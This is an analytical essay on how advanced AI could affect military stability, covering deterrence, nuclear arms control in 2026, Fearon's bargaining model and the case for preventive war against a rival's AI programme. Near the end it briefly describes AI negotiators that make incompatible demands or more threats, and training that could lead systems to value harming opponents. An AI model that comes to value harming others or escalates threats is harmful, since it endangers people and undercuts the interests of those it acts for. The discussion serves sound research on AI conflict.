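# Sources of long-run military instability in a civilisation with advanced AI

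## What military stability means and what advanced AI could change

Military stability means that states able to fight one another have little reason to start a war or arm for one. American and Soviet strategists developed most of the vocabulary for discussing it during the Cold War, with nuclear missiles and bombers in mind. Researchers now apply that vocabulary to advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, including research, planning and running military forces. It is uncertain how well the vocabulary carries over. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports interviews with senior defence officials, laboratory directors and scholars, none of whom felt confident of predicting the outcome.

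### Deterrence and the two kinds of stability

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it should expect to lose more than it would gain. If a government values a piece of territory at 10 and the damage from retaliation at 100, an 11 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. NATO relied on this reasoning when it threatened to answer a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with nuclear weapons. The threat was never fully believable, because carrying it out would have brought Soviet missiles down on Western cities, but perhaps it didn't have to be. Smaller conflicts can still happen under nuclear deterrence. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. Both governments then took steps to avoid escalation, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary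 of the Stockholm peace research institute's yearbook.

A threat to retaliate deters little if the opponent's first strike would destroy the weapons needed to carry it out. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate devastatingly after absorbing an attack. The United States gained a very robust form of it by putting ballistic missiles on submarines, which could stay hidden at sea whatever happened to the bases on land. According to Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, American war plans relied heavily on striking first until those missiles were developed in the late 1950s.

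Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first when war looks likely. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the first long account of it in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He saw that fear of the other side's first strike can push a government to strike even if it wanted no war. The standard example is Soviet planning in the 1960s, which relied entirely on pre-empting an American attack, partly because Moscow was convinced that the Americans meant to pre-empt.

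The design of a weapon can create this pressure. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 100 destroys 50 silos and has no missiles left, while the other side still has 50. If every missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and still have 80. Firing first is an advantage only in the second case. The US government used this kind of reasoning in 2010 to justify moving its land-based missiles to one warhead each.

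Arms-race stability means that neither side gains much by building up its arms faster than the other. The United States and the Soviet Union sought it in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. A country that expects some of its missiles to be intercepted will build more of them, so the treaty's preamble, quoted in an article in Russia in Global Affairs, linked limits on defences to curbing the race in offensive arms. American and Soviet experts treated crisis stability and arms-race stability as the two parts of "strategic stability", according to CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland.

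The security dilemma underlies both: what one state does to protect itself makes others less safe. In early 1962 the Soviet leNikita Khrushchev learned that the Americans had examined a plan for a first strike the summer before. This helped persuade him to send missiles to Cuba, and those missiles frightened the Americans in turn.

Some doubt that these ideas kept the peace. Yost (2011) argues that proponents of the stability models overestimated their usefulness, given later evidence about Soviet decisions. The essay *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* adds that Schelling and the US government wanted both stability and coercion, which often conflict. Acton grants that wars have political causes, and claims only that once relations have broken down, for whatever reason, it is better that nobody feels pressure to fire first. He also cautions against relying too heavily on calculations like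 the one about silos, because they leave out panic, bad advice and misperception. A frightened government may also be more likely to fire a few weapons as a warning than to attempt a disarming strike. Within those limits the concept is sound, though it explains more about how a crisis could escalate than about why rivals quarrel in the first place.

### A safer force can still provoke a build-up

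Acton regards crisis instability and arms-race instability as one phenomenon on different timescales. A government that fears a first strike can raise its alert level within hours, move existing missiles within months, or build new ones over years. But even if the same fear drives both kinds of instability, China's present build-up suggests that a country can make its forces safe from a first strike without reducing both.

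Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from about 600 a year earlier. The US Defense Department believes that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, and China is also developing an early-warning system. According to Kristensen and Korda, the apparent purpose is a stronger second-strike capability. This improves crisis stability, because a Chinese leader with hundreds of launchers has less reason to fear losing them all in the first hour of a war, and so less reason to fire early.

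Washington sees the same silos as a growing threat. SIPRI reports that American advocates of a larger arsenal cite China's deployments when they call for more warheads on existing launchers. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, names American worry about the build-up as one of the main obstacles to extending the last treaty that limited Russian and American forces. China's silos have therefore helped to start an arms race, even though they make its force safer in a crisis.

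If China had to launch its silo-based missiles before incoming warheads landed, its leader would have only minutes to decide whether a warning was real, which would create a separate danger in a crisis. Nobody outside the Chinese government can be sure how much of the build-up comes from fear of a first strike and how much from ambition or bureaucratic momentum.

### Nuclear arms control in 2026

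The treaty, New START, lapsed in February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep observing its central limits while the two sides negotiated a successor, but President Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The American government wants China included. China has consistently refused on the ground that its arsenal is much smaller, which is true. Russia has perhaps 4,400 usable warheads, and even if China had 1,000 by 2030, that would be about a quarter of either the Russian or the American stockpile. On 19 November the three presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". They gave no time frame and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

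Analysts already describe the United States, Russia and China as three nuclear "peers". China is still only forecast to match the other two in warheads, but it already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either. Three powers are harder to balance than two. Two rivals can both be content with equal forces, but if each of three insists on matching the other two combined, they cannot all be satisfied unless they have no weapons, because each would need at least half of the total.

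The wider treaty system is in poor shape too. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states forgo nuclear weapons, and in return the nuclear powers are supposed to move towards disarmament. In May, its review conference became the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. The immediate cause was apparently that the United States insisted on references to Iran's nuclear programme (Arms Control Association, *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*, 2026).

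Arbatov (2019) predicted in *Nuclear Deterrence* that without such agreements, deterrence would fuel an endless arms race and any serious crisis between great powers would bring them to the brink of nuclear war. It is too early to say whether the prediction holds. Usable warheads worldwide rose by roughly 130 during 2025, to about 9,745, but that was before New START lapsed, and part of the rise reflects new information about Russia. Outsiders will also find the prediction harder to test, because they relied on the treaty's declarations for official figures on deployed forces.

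Secrecy makes it hard to judge how much nuclear forces use AI. Kristensen and Korda report a general assumption that AI does support work, such as predicting maintenance needs and running training simulators, and has no part in launch authority. Governments increasingly agree that machines must not replace human judgement in a nuclear launch, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) points out that they have no agreed definitions or rules to back this up.

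### How far the nuclear analogy fits AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs and have civilian and military uses, and serious people fear that either could cause a global catastrophe. Unlike nuclear weapons, though, AI is a general-purpose technology, which spreads through a whole economy and has uses nearly everywhere. Such technologies often change war indirectly. Pruet and colleagues give the example of the marine chronometer, an instrument for commercial navigation that let ships fix their longitude. European navies could soon threaten countries that had been safe from them.

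The difference matters most for arms-race stability. Once a country is certain it can retaliate, another hundred warheads add little to its safety and have no economic value in peacetime. Better AI is useful in medicine, industry and science whether or not a rival exists, so the leading country has a reason to keep improving it even when unthreatened. It is hard to see at what point such a country would agree to stop. The scholars in Hatz's review tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race for this reason, though they allow that it may include one over military applications.

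AI is also harder to control than nuclear weapons. States ran the early nuclear programmes, whereas private firms dominate AI. Pruet and colleagues think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. Inspectors can count missiles, but software is easy to copy and hard to detect. Some researchers suggest that inspectors could track the specialised chips that AI runs on, much as they track uranium. However, chips give off no radiation, and once somebody has released a trained model, controlling chips may no longer contain it. Governments also lack a shared sense of danger about AI, because no event has done for it what Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons.

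Hatz still defends the comparison because much of its value is in showing what will fail. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union refused, and one reading is that it saw the plan as an attempt to make the American lead permanent. A plan for AI that froze the leader's advantage would probably be rejected too.

### What advanced AI could change

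Cold War strategists could treat several features of war as fixed, or at least as slow to change. Advanced AI could shift at least these:

- Speed of decision: machines may act on a warning before leaders have time to judge it.
- Visibility of forces: better sensors and inference may expose hidden submarines and missiles, while research inside a data centre stays out of sight.
- Cost of fighting: a government that risks machines in place of soldiers pays a lower political price for war.
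- Rate of production: automated laboratories and factories may turn out new weapons much faster than people can.
- Number of capable actors: cheap AI could arm small groups, and very expensive AI could leave only two countries in the contest.
- Ability to make binding promises: AI might help rivals to check or enforce agreements that they cannot now trust.

Most of these changes could either strengthen or weaken stability. For example, better knowledge of a rival's forces can calm a government that would otherwise fear a surprise attack, but it can also convince a government that its own surprise attack would succeed.

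### The transition and the settled long run

Much of the disagreement about AI and war comes from failing to distinguish two periods. In the current transition, capabilities change fast and unevenly. In the settled long run, rivals have similar mature technology, and few discoveries remain that could upset the military balance.

The typical danger of the transition is a sudden shift in power. Pruet and colleagues consider a country that is behind another in AI. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the weaker country loses more by attacking than by waiting, but if they arrive abruptly and give the leader a decisive advantage, attacking the leader's AI programme may seem less bad than waiting. Preventive war and sabotage are therefore mainly risks of the transition, as are misjudging the balance of power and relying on machines that nobody has tried in a real crisis.

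Military technology could advance extremely fast. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster. Ten years later the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate, before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class missile submarines had gone on its first deployment. Perry World House argues that what matters is how fast armed forces can absorb a technology, and that they absorb it slowly. This is a good reason for calm about weapons in the field, but it is less reassuring about preventive war, because a government that strikes early acts on what it expects a rival to have, and those expectations can change much faster than armed forces can acquire weapons.

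In the long run the motive for preventive war should weaken, since nobody will expect a rival to leap ahead. Stability will then depend more on the technology itself and the number of actors. If attack is still cheaper than defence when technology has matured, no later invention will reverse that advantage. If many actors can do great harm, deterrence has to work on every one of them. A risk that a government might reasonably accept for a dangerous decade would also be ruinous if it were permanent. For example, a constant one-in-a-thousand annual chance of catastrophic war would add up to about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years.

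Some dangers, such as fast machines escalating a clash, exist in both periods, though untested machines are more likely to escalate by mistake. The transition may also determine which rivals remain. One state could emerge with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. There would then be no balance of power to keep stable, and everyone else's safety would depend on what that state chose to do.

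## Why rivals fight when both would gain from a settlement

War destroys lives, money and often part of what the two sides are fighting over. Both would do better to agree beforehand on the division that the war would have produced. The political scientist James Fearon thought that most explanations of war ignored this. A government may expect to gain from fighting, but that does not explain why it could not gain more by negotiating. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) set out a simple model of the problem, which researchers now apply to AI.

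### The bargaining model

Suppose that two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise B does. War also inflicts losses of cA on A and cB on B, both measured as shares of the prize. On average, A can therefore expect p − cA from a war and B can expect 1 − p − cB. A does better by settling than by fighting if it gets more than p − cA, and B does better by settling if A gets less than p + cB. The settlements between those two points make up the bargaining range, and both sides prefer any of them to war.

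Suppose A and B are disputing something worth 1, A's probability of winning a war over it (p) is 0.6, and war would destroy 0.1 of value for each side. A then expects 0.5 from fighting and B expects 0.3, so any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both. This range is 0.2 wide, which is the total value the war would destroy. If A grew stronger and p rose to 0.8, the range would move to between 0.7 and 0.9 but stay just as wide. An unequal balance of power is therefore not in itself a reason for war, because the weaker side can accept less.

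How large a war's losses seem to each side depends on how much that side values what is at stake. The deaths of ten thousand soldiers would be a very large loss relative to the value of fishing rights, but a small one relative to national survival.

Fearon also assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that each state acts as a single person would. He knows the second assumption is often false, because leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. He considers this very important in practice, but wants to know whether war could happen without it.

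### Three ways bargaining fails

One side may know more than the other about its own strength or willingness to fight. Suppose A knows only that war would cost B between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely, and A can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand. Demanding 0.6 carries no risk of war, because B would accept even if fighting cost it nothing. If A demands 0.65, B will fight whenever its cost is below 0.05, so there is a 25 per cent chance of war. A's average result still rises slightly, from 0.60 to about 0.61, and no other demand does better. A rational government would therefore accept a 25 per cent chance of war to gain little more than 1 per cent of the prize.

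A government could ask its rival how much it minds fighting, but the rival would claim not to mind at all, whatever the truth. On 18 July 1914 the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering" from Russia over Serbia. Three days later Russia warned that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, and German leaders, who knew that Russia had reason to bluff, took little notice. A government can make its warnings more believable by doing something that a bluffer would be reluctant to do, such as mobilising troops, but the most persuasive actions often make war more likely.

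Private information can also make both sides too optimistic. If A's estimate of its own chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of that chance by more than cA + cB, no settlement will look acceptable to both. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked at once. With a gap of about 0.5, the war would have had to cost more than half of the prize to leave room for a deal. Japan had good intelligence on Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved. It was willing to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but it could not prove its strength without revealing how it planned to win.

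Bargaining can fail even if neither side has any secrets. A commitment problem arises when a settlement would suit both sides today but one of them will later have reason to break it. This is the usual explanation of preventive war, in which one side expects the other to grow stronger. It also explains how an advantage in striking first can cause war. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.5 if B does, and war costs each side 0.1, as before. A would break any settlement that gave it less than 0.65, and B would break any that gave A more than 0.6, so no settlement would hold. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet they had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks such advantages more plausibly narrow the range of settlements both sides would keep, which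 makes other problems harder to solve.

Some concessions strengthen the side that receives them, which can then demand more. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands near Leningrad, largely because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Advanced computer chips could pose the same problem, since a country that obtained them in a settlement could use them to become stronger and then demand better terms.

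Lastly, the prize may be impossible to divide, like a throne or a holy site. Fearon finds this less convincing, because governments can usually add money or other issues to the bargain, take turns, or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. If a government refuses to draw lots, the reason is probably domestic politics or a fear that the loser will fight anyway, which is a commitment problem. A decisive strategic advantage gained through AI looks indivisible because of the same commitment problem. The leader could share the wealth it brought, but others would have no way to hold it to a promise to do so.

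Secrets and unenforceable promises are always present in international politics, yet most disputes end without war. Fearon accepts this objection, but replies that one must know how bargaining fails before asking when it will. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke goes further, arguing that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one particular crisis led to war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If he is right, the model cannot predict individual wars, but it can still help to judge whether a technology makes war more likely.

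### Whether AI makes strength harder to judge

In some ways AI makes the problem of private information worse. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles. Tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often measure the wrong thing, so two governments could draw different conclusions about the balance of power from the same results. According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's model to AI, outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images but cannot easily tell what algorithms run inside it. Judging the algorithms is harder still when developers keep their best models to themselves, though spies can uncover some of what is hidden.

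Hidden cyber intrusions are perhaps more worrying. A government usually knows its own weaknesses better than its rival does, but Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems. Suppose A has secretly gained the ability to disable B's air defences, which raises A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.75. If war would cost each side 0.1, A will want at least 0.65, while B, still believing that A's chance is 0.5, will concede at most 0.6. A could close the gap by telling B what it has done, but B would then repair the fault and A would lose its advantage. Japan had the same difficulty in 1904, although Russia could at least have sent observers to look at the Japanese army.

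On the other hand, AI may help governments to monitor arms agreements, and it may be less prone than people to wishful thinking. Better judgement would matter because many mistakes about strength probably don't come from secrets. If they did, leaders should take a rival's refusal to back down as a sign that it is stronger than they had supposed. Fearon knew of no clear case of leaders reasoning this way about military strength, and suggested that the difficulty of analysing a war may matter more than secret information. Better forecasting could help with that difficulty, but it would do little to reveal what rivals hide on purpose.

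Better information can even leave the side that has it worse off. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a simple game in which an AI can privately tell a defender the true state of affairs, and the attacker knows that it will. The attacker therefore chooses a different move, which leaves the defender with a payoff of 2 instead of the 3 it would have had without the AI. The defender would avoid this loss if the AI could commit in advance to staying silent. But once the AI has seen the facts, telling the defender always helps, so the attacker would not believe that it would stay silent.

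### Kreps's case for moving quickly

The political scientist Sarah Kreps considers uncertainty the main danger of the transition to advanced AI. Her chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection, is about the period when everyone expects advanced AI but nobody knows how close a rival is to it. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Because prolonged uncertainty creates more chances to miscalculate, she thinks it may be safer to develop advanced AI quickly, provided that rivals can observe one another's progress. Once it exists, governments could use it to simulate how an opponent would interpret a blockade or a mobilisation. If rivals' simulations produced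 similar results, they would misread each other less often.

Kreps assumes what she calls a moderate level of transparency. Governments could follow each other's published test results, scale of training and data-centre energy use, but would not see each other's code. She admits that this involves a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that discloses its progress may lose out to one that does not. She also accepts that AI forecasts will sometimes be wrong, and wants armed forces to find out how the forecasts fail before relying on them.

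She is right that uncertainty is dangerous, and the bargaining model shows why. But her remedy combines speed and transparency, and most of the benefit would come from transparency. A fast race without transparency would shorten the uncertain period but make each year of it worse, because a government's estimate of its rival would go out of date sooner. A race also gives both sides more reason to keep secrets. In the same collection, Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues that speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security to get ahead.

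It is also unclear whether the uncertainty would end when advanced AI arrived. Kreps expected its arrival to take another 15 to 30 years. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect it within a decade and that a few think it is already here. If experts cannot agree on whether it has arrived, governments may not notice a moment when the uncertainty ends. Even once it clearly had arrived, a rival would still have secrets and a reason to exaggerate its willingness to fight.

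Transparency has risks, since a government that learns more about a rival's programme may become more alarmed by it. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly because he had learned accurate information about American plans. Greater openness probably helps on balance, but the case for it doesn't depend on going faster.

### When machines replace soldiers

Advanced AI could also lower the costs of war in the model. If robots do most of the fighting, a government loses equipment instead of people. Suppose each side's cost falls from 0.1 to 0.02 while p stays at 0.6. The bargaining range then shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to 0.58–0.62. Before, the two sides could disagree about A's chance of winning by up to 0.2 and still find a settlement. Now a disagreement of more than 0.04 rules out a settlement, and few generals can estimate their chances that precisely.

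Each war would also destroy only a fifth as much of what the two sides value, so total losses would fall unless wars became at least five times as common. How often wars would occur depends on whose costs fall. In the earlier example, where A did not know B's cost, the chance of war was 25 per cent. The table shows the same calculation when machines lower only A's cost, and then when they lower both sides' costs.

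| | A's cost | B's cost, unknown to A | A's best demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers on both sides | 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.65 | 25% |
| Machines for A only | 0.02 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.69 | 45% |
| Machines for both | 0.02 | 0 to 0.04 | 0.61 | 25% |

If only A has machines, its lower costs lead it to risk a larger demand, and war becomes almost twice as likely. If both have them, the costs of war and the uncertainty about those costs shrink together, so the risk of war stays the same, but the wars are much less destructive. The exact figures depend on the assumption that all of B's possible costs are equally likely. Fearon proves more generally that there is always some risk of war in this model once A's costs are low enough. In the real world, uncertainty about who would win may not shrink as costs do, in which case lower costs would make war more frequent even between two well-equipped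 rivals.

Losses in war may also fall less than governments expect. A government that starts a war expecting to lose only machines may find that the enemy attacks its cities. The model leaves out harm to bystanders, which neither side has much reason to consider.

Lower casualties could lead to more wars by making the public more willing to support them. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke describe survey experiments in which Americans were generally more willing to support drone attacks than ground operations. This fits the worry that replacing soldiers with machines removes a restraint on leaders. The experiments are weaker evidence about wars between great powers, where drones would not protect the public from retaliation.

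### Why AI negotiators might still fight

Governments may eventually let AI systems negotiate for them, or make most of the decisions in a crisis. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London institute, have argued that even very capable systems are not guaranteed to find a settlement that both sides prefer to war when one exists. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* sets out the institute's programme of work on this problem.

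AI systems could have advantages as negotiators. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes two AI systems that copy themselves and let the copies inspect each other. The copies would report back only what was needed for a bargain, such as each side's chance of winning, and nothing about secret weapons. A similar method could have helped Japan in its negotiations with Russia before they went to war in 1904. AI systems might also be able to bind themselves to agreements in ways that governments cannot.

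Clifton gives three reasons why rivals might still fight. Systems able to start a war may appear before any that can inspect one another. Making a system transparent may take time that its owner cannot spare during a race. Finally, a very complex system's willingness to fight may be too hard to summarise or verify, however advanced the technology, and this could be true even of whole civilisations in the far future. Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) supports the general point that making the parties cleverer may not help, because bargaining fails as a result of the incentives they face.

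Rivals may also fail to settle, even if both are perfectly honest and reliable, because each may commit itself to a demand before it knows what the other has committed to. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) illustrates this with two AI assistants arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second slot is the reverse, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both sides get nothing. Each side thinks the other's assistant will probably give way to a firm demand. Given that belief, it is rational for each to instruct its own assistant to insist on its favourite slot, so both insist and the meeting doesn't happen.

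Their remedy is to let the assistants renegotiate. Each still makes its demand, but if the demands clash, they switch to a fallback that both would accept, such as the third slot. The military equivalent would be a lottery that gave A the same chance of getting the territory as a war would. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that both sides do at least as well by being willing to renegotiate, if neither expects the other to punish it for this. Each is then sure of getting at least the smallest share it could receive in any efficient settlement, which here is 1. But the proof assumes that the programs can read each other's code exactly, and rival armed forces would be very reluctant to allow that.

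Even rivals who can make binding agreements may fail to reach one if they disagree about what would happen without it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, discuss a version of the game of Chicken in which each player can dare or swerve. If both dare, each loses 9. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. When each player expects the other to swerve, each expects to get 5 by daring, and no agreement can give 5 to both.

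The proposed solution is for the players to agree beforehand to play a milder version of the game. They choose to dare or swerve using tokens, and the result determines what they really do and what they pay each other. If both dare, they lose only 2 each on average. A lone darer still gets 5 while the other gets 3, and two swervers get 4 each. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the incentives are unchanged and both players should choose as they would have in the original game. Neither is worse off whatever happens, and they never have to agree on how the original game would have gone. The danger remains, however, because the players produce the average loss of 2 by drawing lots, and about five times in twelve they still have the full collision.

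Giving AI systems some of these abilities could do harm. Clifton warns that a system whose threats are more believable may make more of them, and will sometimes have to carry them out. Training could also produce systems that are too willing to fight. If developers keep the systems that outscore their opponents by the most, a system can succeed by lowering an opponent's score as well as by raising its own, and it may come to value harming opponents.

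Early evidence on how language models bargain is mixed. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), copies of the same model bargained over a price. In about two-thirds of trials where one copy did not know the other's limit, its opening offer was beyond what the other could accept, compared with 5 to 7 per cent when both were fully informed. The uninformed copy usually ended up ahead because the informed one conceded more, as if facing a commitment to a tough position. At least one smaller model did not behave this way. An excessive first offer does little harm when both sides can keep haggling, but in a crisis the other side might respond with force.

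Making each system faithful to its own government would not solve the problem, because faithful negotiators can still make incompatible demands. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* therefore recommends that developers coordinate before they deploy such systems, for example by making their separate negotiators compatible. Rival governments would have to discuss how their negotiators handle a deadlock while keeping most of the design secret. That seems more achievable than sharing code, but each government would still want evidence that the other had built what it promised.

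## Rapid shifts in power and the motive for preventive war

Learning more about a rival can make a settlement harder to reach. Britain spent much of the 1930s unsure what Hitler wanted, and made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him. As it learned more, it became surer that it would rather fight than meet his demands. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) uses this case to argue that theorists had focused too much on what rivals hide from each other. It shows that several kinds of war occur because power is about to shift greatly and quickly, and the side that will gain cannot credibly promise to hold back afterwards. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could produce such a shift.

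### When a declining state prefers to fight

Suppose two states dispute a prize that yields 1 every year. One state is declining, and its chance of winning a war falls from p1 this year to p2 from next year on. The winner keeps the whole prize for good, but a war costs the declining state c every year from then on, whoever wins. The declining state values a benefit next year at δ times the same benefit now, so an income of 1 a year for ever is worth 1/(1 − δ). Fighting this year is therefore worth (p1 − c)/(1 − δ) to it.

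To keep the peace this year, the rising state can offer at most the whole prize, which is worth 1. From next year it will be stronger, and will offer only what the other side could get by fighting then, which is p2 − c a year. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + δ(p2 − c)/(1 − δ). Comparing the two values and rearranging, the declining state fights if

p1 − δp2 > (1 − δ)(1 + c)

Fearon derived this condition, in different symbols, and Powell later gave a more general one. If p1 = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and c = 0.2, fighting gives the declining state 0.3 a year, worth 3 in total. If its chance of winning will fall to 0.48, peace can be worth as much as 3.52, so a deal is possible. If its chance will fall to 0.40, peace is worth at most 2.8, so it fights. It prefers war whenever its chance will fall below about 0.42.

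Neither side in this example has any secrets, and the rising state would gladly concede more to avoid the war. But it would have to make those concessions in later years, when it will no longer have any reason to. Fearon points out that the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be attacked.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size, as these cases with the same δ and c show.

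| Fall in the declining state's chance of winning | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.48 | One year | Peace possible |
| 0.50 to 0.30 | One year | War |
| 0.50 to 0.30 | Four years, in equal steps | Peace possible |
| 0.50 to 0.48 | One month | War |

The rising state can make a large concession each year if its rival's decline takes four years, but only a month's worth of the prize can change hands if the decline takes a month. Even a small decline is then enough for war.

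The model assumes that both sides know when the shift will come and how big it will be, that only war can stop it, and that victory ends the rivalry for good. It also treats each state as one person who doesn't mind gambling. Powell shows that a leader may refuse a deal that is good for the country if winning a war would help the leader stay in power. The formula also works only while p2 is at least as large as c, because the rising state's offer cannot fall below zero.

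A further assumption is that the rising state will later bargain as hard as it can. If this is wrong, the analysis makes war look much too likely. In Powell's version, the rising state gives up everything it can credibly promise and keeps only what it could win by fighting. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the dividing line is still about 0.42 with hard bargaining, but drops to about 0.17 in Powell's version.

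The two versions also differ on whether a more destructive war would be a better deterrent. Suppose war destroyed 30 per cent of the prize instead of 20. If the rising state were generous, the declining state would never gain by going to war, however far it declined. If the rising state bargained hard, the threshold for war would move only from 0.42 to 0.40, because fear of a more destructive war would also weaken the declining state's position in later bargaining and so make waiting less attractive.

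If war is so destructive that c is larger than p1, though, fighting is worth less than nothing in either version, and the declining state would do better to lose the whole dispute peacefully. A full nuclear war would surely be that destructive. The case for preventive war over AI therefore depends either on a limited attack that does not escalate, or on a government fearing something worse than losing a dispute, such as the end of the state.

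### What a decisive strategic advantage would change

A lead in AI counts as a decisive strategic advantage only if the leader can keep it. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that adversaries might expect to catch up eventually. A rival that expected to do so in five years would have much less reason to fight.

Rendall and colleagues explain why superintelligence, AI far better than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks, might suddenly bring a decisive advantage. AI systems that did AI research could speed up their own improvement, and because they can be copied, they could soon outnumber people as well as outperform them. In the model, a decisive advantage reduces p2 to zero. In the first example, peace is then worth at most 1 to the declining state, while fighting is still worth 3.

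In practice nobody would be certain that the advantage was coming. Suppose there is a chance q that the rival will gain it and take everything, and that otherwise the balance will not change. With the same numbers and a rival that bargains hard, fighting is worthwhile only if q is above about 26 per cent.

### The argument for preventive war

A government that considered attacking a rival's AI programme would need to believe five things:

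1. AI can give a state a decisive strategic advantage.
2. The rival is close to gaining one.
3. The rival would abuse it.
4. An attack would stop the rival.
5. Waiting would be worse than attacking.

Moderate doubts about each step of an argument like this can make its conclusion unlikely. A government might think there is an even chance that such an advantage is possible, an even chance that the rival is close to it if so, and an even chance that the rival would then abuse it. The chance of all three would be one in eight, less than half of the 26 per cent needed in the example.

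In forthcoming work that Patell and Guest cite, Coates concludes that advanced AI is unlikely to give one state a decisive advantage. The leader would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to a level it could bear, which would require many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* makes a related argument that in conventional war, armed forces adapt to what their enemies do, which limits the chance of an easy victory even for a perfect intelligence. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, by contrast, puts the chance that a state would gain a decisive advantage if it alone had superintelligence at over 50 per cent. It lists ways this might happen, such as outgrowing the rest of the world or inventing wonder weapons, but does not show that any of them would work. The arguments against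 a decisive advantage are stronger so far, though they too concern technology that nobody has built.

In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare", so a government should be slow to conclude that it faces one. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who argue that slow procurement and production also give it time, and they say themselves that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. But a rival's progress in AI is hard to judge from outside, so a government may have to choose between attacking on a guess, which could start a needless war, and waiting for proof, which could leave it too late to act.

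**Whether the rival would abuse it.** The essay on competition and war points out that a rival's superintelligence would be tolerable if the rival could guarantee to share the wealth and leave other countries alone. "Abuse" could mean only that the rising state drives a hard bargain, as in the model, and most states would do that without being cruel or especially greedy. Patell and Guest are concerned with something worse, which they call trampling, where a state uses its advantage to threaten another country's survival. A powerful state seems much more likely to demand better terms than to destroy its rivals, but probably only the second would justify risking a nuclear war.

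In the model, victory removes the rival permanently, but a strike on data centres would achieve much less. Copies of the trained AI systems might survive elsewhere, the researchers would still know how to build them, and the programme could resume in places that are harder to find. The attacker would gain time, which would help a great deal if it were about to catch up but very little otherwise. The strike might also lead a rival with no hostile plans to start making them.

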